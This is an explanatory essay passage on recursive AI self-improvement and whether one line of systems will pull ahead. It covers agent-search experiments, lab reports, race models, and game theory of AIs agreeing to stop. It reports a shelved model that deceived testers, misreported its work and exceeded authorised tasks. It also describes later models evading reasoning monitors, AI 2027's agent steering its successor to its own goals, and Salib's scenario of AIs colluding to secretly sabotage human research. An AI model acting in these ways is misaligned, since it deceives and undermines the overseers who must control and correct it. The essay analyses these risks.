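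The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues built on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, borrows more selectively. It looks for a task that agents from two lines have attempted and at least one has failed. The agent chosen for editing reads the record of the other's attempt, works out what the other did differently, and writes its own version of whatever seems useful. The system never copies code between lines, and the child stays in the editing agent's line.

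A comparison like this helps because a failure usually has several possible causes. Suppose a task requires finding the right file, understanding the bug, editing the code and running the tests, and an agent fails because one of these abilities is faulty. Picking one at random to repair gives a 1 in 4 chance of being right. If another agent solved the task with the same methods for finding files and running tests, those two are probably fine, and choosing between the other two raises the chance to 1 in 2. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model. The result depends on the comparison correctly ruling out abilities that aren't faulty, and in their simulations the advantage disappears without that condition.

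The Mendel Gödel Machine scored 78.3% on the SWE-bench Verified subset and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 73.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 60. The lead on Polyglot was much larger, at 93.2% to 77.9%. Without the step that learns from other lines, the Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot score fell to 74.6%.

This last figure also suggests that the experiments are noisy. The version without borrowing still had one kind of edit that the Huxley-Gödel Machine lacked, in which an agent compares its own attempts at several tasks, so it should have done at least as well. Instead it scored 3.3 points lower. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many times they could repeat the searches. The difference on Polyglot is large enough to take seriously, but the one on SWE-bench Verified could easily be luck.

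Borrowing can also turn the small tree into a network. Suppose that E, before building F, reads D's record and writes its own version of D's search tool. F still has one parent, and its code still descends from A, C and E, but one of its abilities came from D, which had built on B. If we draw an arrow for every contribution, two routes now lead from A to F. All five earlier agents have contributed to the winner, including B and D, which had looked like wasted effort.

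Faults can spread along the same arrows. Gong and colleagues point out that an evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks broken permissions may keep favouring unsafe changes. If D's tool contained such a change, the operators of a pure tree could remove it by deleting D and its descendants. In the network, they would also have to inspect F.

### How far the results reach

None of these searches changed a language model's weights, so the scaffold could only make better use of abilities the model already had. This limits how far the improvement could go. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested that future agents could rewrite their own training programs, but left this out because of the computing it would need.

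The main experiments also kept the rule for choosing parents fixed, even with hyperagents, which could edit almost everything else. People had decided that the search should branch and how widely. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report some preliminary experiments in which the system changes this rule itself. We need more evidence of that kind to say whether a self-improving program would keep many lines going if it could change the rule.

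Most of the evidence comes from two coding benchmarks, one of which is faulty. Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because they understood that all its tasks were solvable. OpenAI later audited 138 of its problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. This implies that at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty in this way. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Comparisons between two searches on the same tasks should be more reliable than absolute scores, since both searches are scored with the same bad tests. However, a search that selects agents by these scores may also favour agents that satisfy bad tests.

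### From scaffolds to whole models

A developer can run more lines when editing scaffolds than when training new models. Weng and colleagues estimate that a complete SWE-bench search with 60 agents cost about $13,000, or roughly $220 per agent. At that price, it makes sense to create dozens of agents and discard most of them. Nobody could do this with full-size models, because each requires a long and expensive training run. A developer could try many lines with small models and then use the best method to train a single large one, but the method might not work as well at the larger size.

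The ability to go back should carry over more easily. Returning to the best version accounted for more than half of the archive's advantage on SWE-bench, and it requires only one line and a set of saved files. A developer whose latest round of training made a model worse can restart from earlier weights. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that changes to a scaffold are generally faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model, but that changes to a model make its gains more lasting. Undoing a bad training run also wastes everything spent on it, whereas a bad edit can be undone at almost no cost.

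Borrowing is harder outside these searches. An agent can read another agent's record, recognise a good search tool and write its own, but it can't copy a skill out of another model's weights this way. Models can learn from each other's output, but experiments on subliminal learning showed that they may then acquire traits nobody meant to pass on. The agents in these searches also shared everything freely because one research team ran them all, and competing companies have little reason to share.

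A line of scaffolds can, however, outlast the model it started with. Zhang, Hu and colleagues put their best SWE-bench scaffold around a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting scaffold with the same model. But on Polyglot, a scaffold that had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini was only 1.2 points ahead of the starting scaffold when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer could therefore have one line of models and many lines of scaffolds at once, keeping some scaffold improvements through each change of model and having to find others again.

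## Will one line of AI systems pull ahead, or will many advance together?

Several AI companies are each developing a line of models, and people still choose the direction of every line. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the American policy institute RAND, states that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. For one line to pull far ahead, its models would probably have to speed up their own development so much that other companies could not copy the results quickly enough to keep up.

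### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic said that Claude leads 26% of its model research and encouraged other companies to publish similar figures. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in the same month, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks. We can't tell from these announcements which company is ahead, because Anthropic gave a share of all its model research, while OpenAI described what a system can do.

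Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

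Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Those 800 hours are roughly ten times what two people work in a week, so the agents weren't necessarily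 more efficient per hour. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules.

Human review may soon limit the pace of AI research. Anthropic warns that it will become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Suppose review took 10% of the time when people did all the work themselves. If AI did the other 90% instantly, research would go only ten times as fast, however many agents the company ran.

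OpenAI also uses its models to help make later ones. It first gave models a significant role in supervising another model's training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In November, OpenAI rated that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given a publicly released model that rating. The blogger thezvi quotes the rating from the model's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined High as roughly the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reserved the next level, Critical, for fully automated AI research.

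Outsiders can't tell from any of this how much AI is speeding up a company's line of systems. Sarma and colleagues note that the leading companies don't systematically report how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a new model's improvement came from an AI's ideas.

Released models are easy to compare. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same in November, thezvi reports. Anthropic had previously been behind. But a public index can't include unreleased models, so it could miss the lead that matters most.

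### GPT-6.1 Astra and the line that continued

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it announced that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it did so because, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

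Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also briefly paused training for its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, so the line continued even though one branch had stopped, at least as a product.

After a bad round of training, a company can restart from earlier weights, such as those of the base model, which is the network before the final stages of training that shape its behaviour. OpenAI could have made GPT-6.2 by further training the base model, GPT-6 or GPT-6.1, and the version number doesn't show which.

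GPT-6.1 could also have influenced later models that weren't trained from its weights. A model that the public never uses can still write code, grade answers or produce training data inside the company. To remove GPT-6.1's influence completely, OpenAI would have to stop using its work as well as its weights.

Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles GPT-6.1's inaccurate reports, but it is only weak evidence that the later models inherited the fault.

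The November release also had two branches. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Only Astra reached the High level for self-improvement, so it will presumably do more of the work on later models, and Sol could contribute little even if millions of people use it.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

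In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI could outgrow everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" means one AI's very sudden rise.

Yudkowsky thought a small project could pull ahead. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, yet only humans build cities and computers. A modest improvement in design can therefore have enormous effects. Also, what evolution produced never improved how evolution works, whereas an AI could use every gain to find the next one. A team with a few crucial insights might have an AI that overtook the rest of the world within weeks or even hours.

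Hanson thought improvement would come from many small innovations, most of which would spread. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years with industry. Another such jump could bring a doubling time of a month or less. But no single farm or factory took over the world during the earlier jumps, because others traded with the pioneers and copied them.

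Hanson imagined a company with tools so good that it could use them to make better tools. To outgrow the world economy, it would have to improve on its own nearly everything it depended on. Real companies do better by specialising and buying whatever else they need. An AI project that kept its discoveries secret would likewise have to compete with the combined discoveries of projects that shared theirs.

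Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about what makes a system intelligent. If intelligence comes from a few deep principles, one team could find them first and keep them to itself. If it comes from a huge stock of particular skills and knowledge, no team is likely to collect it all alone. Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned, while Hanson expected the systems that shared well to win.

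Today's industry fits Hanson's view better in several respects. Training a leading model takes vast data centres and much of the text people have written. Anthropic writes that most progress is incremental and that ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. The main methods have also spread to many companies.

But a single network can now write code, translate and do mathematics, which is closer to one general design than to a market of traded parts. Yudkowsky would also have expected that a developer can't move a skill from one network's weights into a differently trained network. Neither point settles the debate, because both men were mainly arguing about what happens once AIs do the research without people, which hasn't happened yet.

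### Bostrom, Drexler and *AI 2027*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that the outcome depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If this takes hours or days, he thinks one project would probably gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. If it takes decades, several projects would probably advance together. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

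Bostrom relates the speed to two quantities:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, and suppose it does all the work on itself, so that optimization power equals *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, and intelligence grows by the same percentage every month. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and the monthly percentage keeps rising. Human effort makes this less extreme in practice, because people's contribution doesn't grow with the system's intelligence.

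Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether recursive improvement would involve a single improving system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task, including those in AI research. One service might propose network designs, another run experiments, and another test the results. Together they could improve AI recursively, although none of them rewrites itself or has a goal beyond its current task.

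Companies already divide the work like this to some extent. At Anthropic, Claude agents write code, and an automated Claude reviewer checks it for mistakes before it is merged. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But Drexler's services could be many different systems, whereas Anthropic can use one model for both jobs. The reviewer may then miss the same kinds of mistakes that the writer does.

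*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives each major developer its own line of models. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation to speed up work on the next, and eventually runs hundreds of thousands of copies of one model as researchers. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, catches up partly by stealing a model's weights. OpenBrain's Agent-4 then tries to build Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. In one of the two endings, Agent-5 and DeepCent's best model design a joint successor, so the two lines merge. The scenario illustrates how a race between separate lines could end with a single system, though it is fiction and not evidence that this will happen.

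Some recent papers describe an intelligence explosion that takes place across a population of agents. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) compares it to the growth of a city, where the gains come from specialised members working together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) suggests that general intelligence could first appear in a group of agents that are each less capable than a person.

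Anthropic's research agents, which shared their findings, are a small example of many systems advancing together. But one developer owned all of them, so a population of agents doesn't imply a balance of power between companies. Hanson's argument requires the gains to reach other parties. A million cooperating agents inside one data centre could give their owner the lead that Bostrom had in mind.

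### What is a three-month lead worth?

Suppose two companies follow the same path and one is three months ahead. Let capability double every four months, which is about how fast Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete is growing. The leader is then ahead by a constant ratio:

2^(*t*/4) / 2^((*t* − 3)/4) = 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68

The ratio is the same after a year or ten years. If the leader pauses for a month while its competitor carries on, the lead falls to two months and the ratio to 1.41.

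Growth could also speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that this is the important part, because AI works so much faster than people. Bostrom's formula gives a simple version of this speedup when capability, *I*, improves at a rate of *I*². The leader's capability can then be 1/(12 − *t*) after *t* months, and the follower's 1/(15 − *t*). The leader starts only 1.25 times as capable as the follower but is 4 times as capable by month 11.

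Progress might instead approach a ceiling. In the last row of the table below, each company halves its remaining distance to the ceiling every four months. The leader started six months before month 0, and the follower started three months before it.

| How capability grows | Ratio at month 0 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
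| Speeds up with capability | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Levels off | 1.59 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The follower is exactly three months behind in every row, but how much the leader can gain in three months differs between rows. In the second row, the follower reaches the leader's month-11 level in month 14. The formula for the leader breaks down before then, because it gives infinite capability at month 12. Something must therefore slow the leader before month 12, and the follower might catch up while that happens.

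A ratio of 4 isn't necessarily decisive either. Four times the research ability doesn't bring four times the factories, money or soldiers, and the leader has only three months to achieve something its competitors can't later undo. It might try to do this through cyberattacks. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as potentially able to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems. A developer that had such a model three months before anyone else could protect its own computers first and break into a competitor's.

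Copying reduces the lead. If the follower could reproduce every advance within a month, it would never be more than a month behind. The leader would then be 1.19 times ahead under steady doubling. At month 11 of the accelerating race, it would be 2 times ahead instead of 4.

Copying may also be gradual. Suppose that copying alone would shrink the logarithm of the ratio between the two companies at a continuous rate of 20% a month. Under steady doubling, the ratio falls from 1.68 to about 1.17 in six months. In the accelerating race, it falls from 1.25 to about 1.13 just after month 7, then rises to only about 1.3 by month 11, because the leader is now growing faster than the follower can copy. So copying can keep a race close for most of its length but fail to do so near the end.

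Companies copy their competitors by reading their papers, hiring their staff, and training models on the output of their models (*distillation*). OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2, according to the model's system card. If every leading developer did the same and stopped publishing, leads would last longer.

Theft could remove a lead much faster. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over one agent might be able to steal the latest weights, though running many copies would still require a lot of hardware.

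### What happens if one line stops?

With several lines, improvement can continue after one of them ends. The earlier calculation for a single line gave each generation a 0.9 chance of producing the next, and so a chance of about 0.35 of reaching ten generations. If ten such lines are independent, the chance that at least one gets there is

1 − (1 − 0.35)^10 ≈ 0.99.

Separate lines help much less when the goal takes many generations to reach. Becoming 100 times as capable takes 49 generations with gains of 10% each, and one line has about a 0.6% chance of completing them all. With ten independent lines, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 6%, and it would take around 120 lines to make it even.

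Improvement is much more likely to continue if developers can restart a stopped line by copying another. Suppose there are two lines, and whenever one stops, its developer copies the other's latest system and carries on from there. Improvement then ends only if both stop in the same generation, which has a probability of 0.01. The chance of getting through 49 generations is 0.99^49, or about 61%, compared with about 1% for two lines that never copy. So the copying that keeps a leader from getting far ahead also makes the whole process harder to stop.

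These figures depend on the lines failing independently. Suppose instead that each generation has a 5% chance of an event that stops every line at once, such as a law or a war that cuts off the supply of chips. Other failures are still independent, and each line's overall chance of continuing is still 0.9 per generation. One line then reaches ten generations with probability 0.35, as before. But the chance that at least one of ten lines does so falls from 0.99 to about 0.60. Adding more lines could not raise it above that, because the chance of ten generations without a shared failure is 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

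Real lines share many such risks. Companies compete for the same electricity and advanced chips, and Anthropic lists both among the things that could stall progress. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, so if it has a limit, every line may reach it at about the same time. A widely used dataset or a distilled model could also pass the same fault to several companies' models.

Political reactions can also link the progress of different lines, since a serious accident at one company could lead a government to restrict all of the companies. After a series of incidents in which test versions of their models accessed outside systems, both OpenAI and Anthropic said it would make sense to pace development, Bloomberg reports. Yet OpenAI resumed training and released a stronger model within two months. Competition discourages voluntary pauses, since a company that pauses loses part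 of its lead or falls further behind.

Lines could also stop together because the AIs in them decline to continue. Models with similar training might respond to the danger of a smarter successor in the same way, even if they never communicated. If their reluctance had a common source, having ten lines instead of one would hardly raise the chance that at least one continues.

### Could AIs agree to stop?

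Salib's argument about a single AI does not settle what several AIs would do. An AI might prefer not to build a smarter successor but build one anyway for fear that another AI will do it first. Salib sees the same dynamic among people, who keep developing AI despite the risks. He argues that AIs could overcome it more easily than people can, because they may be able to show one another their code, may be exact copies of one another, and may be few in number.

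How hard this is depends on what each AI would gain by breaking the agreement. Salib suggests in a footnote that AI development may be a *stag hunt*, a game in which each player does best by holding back if all the others do too. In this invented example, X's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Y holds back | Y builds |
|---|---|---|
| X holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| X builds | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If X thinks Y will hold back with probability *p*, holding back gives X an expected payoff of 10*p*, and building gives 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. Even moderate trust is therefore enough to make this agreement work.

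If the only AI to build got 12 instead of 6, perhaps because it could take the other's resources, the game would become a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which X does better by building, whatever Y does. Building gets X 3 more than holding back if Y builds and 2 more if Y holds back, so trusting Y to hold back would not change X's choice. An AI that feared its own successor might value building alone less, which supports Salib's suggestion that the game is a stag hunt. An AI with a good chance of aligning its successor would face something closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

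Even in the stag hunt, the number of AIs matters. Suppose one builder is enough to ruin the agreement, and each of the other AIs will independently hold back with probability 0.9. With eight others, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9^8, or just over 43%, so X should hold back too. With nine others, the chance is about 39%, and X should build. With 36 others, each would have to hold back with a probability of nearly 0.98 for X to do the same.

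Salib imagines three, five or seven AIs capable of self-improvement, which would be few enough to reach an agreement. By comparison, he thinks several dozen research groups could make breakthroughs in AI. The first such AI would need no one else's agreement. But the leading companies are close enough in progress that others might soon follow, and Salib concedes that people would probably keep building more. If each new model joined the agreement with probability 0.95, the chance that all of the first fourteen had joined would be slightly below one half.

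Developers also tend to keep the models that help build successors. If 99 AIs decline to build a successor and one is willing, the next generation will come from that one, even if it is wrong about the danger.

If programs could read each other's code, they could cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. The simplest method is a program that holds back from building only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If someone changed one program to build anyway, the two would no longer match, and the other would stop holding back. But two programs that differed only by a harmless comment would also fail to cooperate.

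Bárász and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a more flexible method, which uses Löb's theorem. Let P be the sentence that X holds back, and Q the sentence that Y does. Each program reads the other's code and holds back exactly when the theory T proves that the other will:

P ↔ □Q and Q ↔ □P.

This looks circular, since each program seems to be waiting for the other. But suppose T proves "P and Q". It then proves both P and Q separately, so □P and □Q are true, and by the two rules so are Q and P. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves

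□(P and Q) → (P and Q).

By Löb's theorem, T proves "P and Q", so both programs hold back. Here the theorem lets two AIs trust each other, although it also keeps an AI from trusting a successor's proofs. Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs that can search only for proofs up to a limited length.

The method needs short programs whose behaviour can be worked out from their code. An AI whose decisions come from billions of weights could show every weight to another AI without either being able to prove what the first will do next. Salib acknowledges that this may be a hard interpretability problem.

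It is also a problem for Salib's wider argument, in which AIs hold back because they can't tell whether a successor will share their goals. If they could read each other's weights well enough to verify a promise, they might also be able to check a successor, and would then have less reason to stop. Another AI of about the same ability should be easier to check than a much more capable one, so Salib's agreement needs AIs that understand neural networks well enough to verify each other's promises but not well enough to check a successor. That could be true for a while, but it is a narrower condition than he suggests.

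Exact copies of a model could coordinate without reading each other's weights. If one copy knows that another is the same program in the same situation, it can expect the other to make the same decision, so the choice is effectively between both holding back and both building a successor. This could make a million copies of one model behave almost like a single party. Real copies rarely have identical instructions and information, though, and one told to finish a training run might decide differently from one told to assess the risks. The argument also doesn't extend to models from different companies.

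AIs that did agree would still have to deal with people. Salib suggests they could secretly obstruct human research as well, and OpenAI is already preparing for similar behaviour. The GPT-6.2 system card, which thezvi quotes, describes how a model could alter test results, generate unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments. OpenAI worries that such sabotage could look like ordinary work and compromise later models. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

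AIs could plausibly delay one line of successors by secretly obstructing work at one company, but that company would fall behind and its competitors would build the next generation. To stop every line, AIs would have to cooperate secretly across all the companies still making progress, and continue to do so as people replaced them with newer models. As Salib notes, their agreement would also have to include any later model that didn't see the danger, or prevent people from making it.
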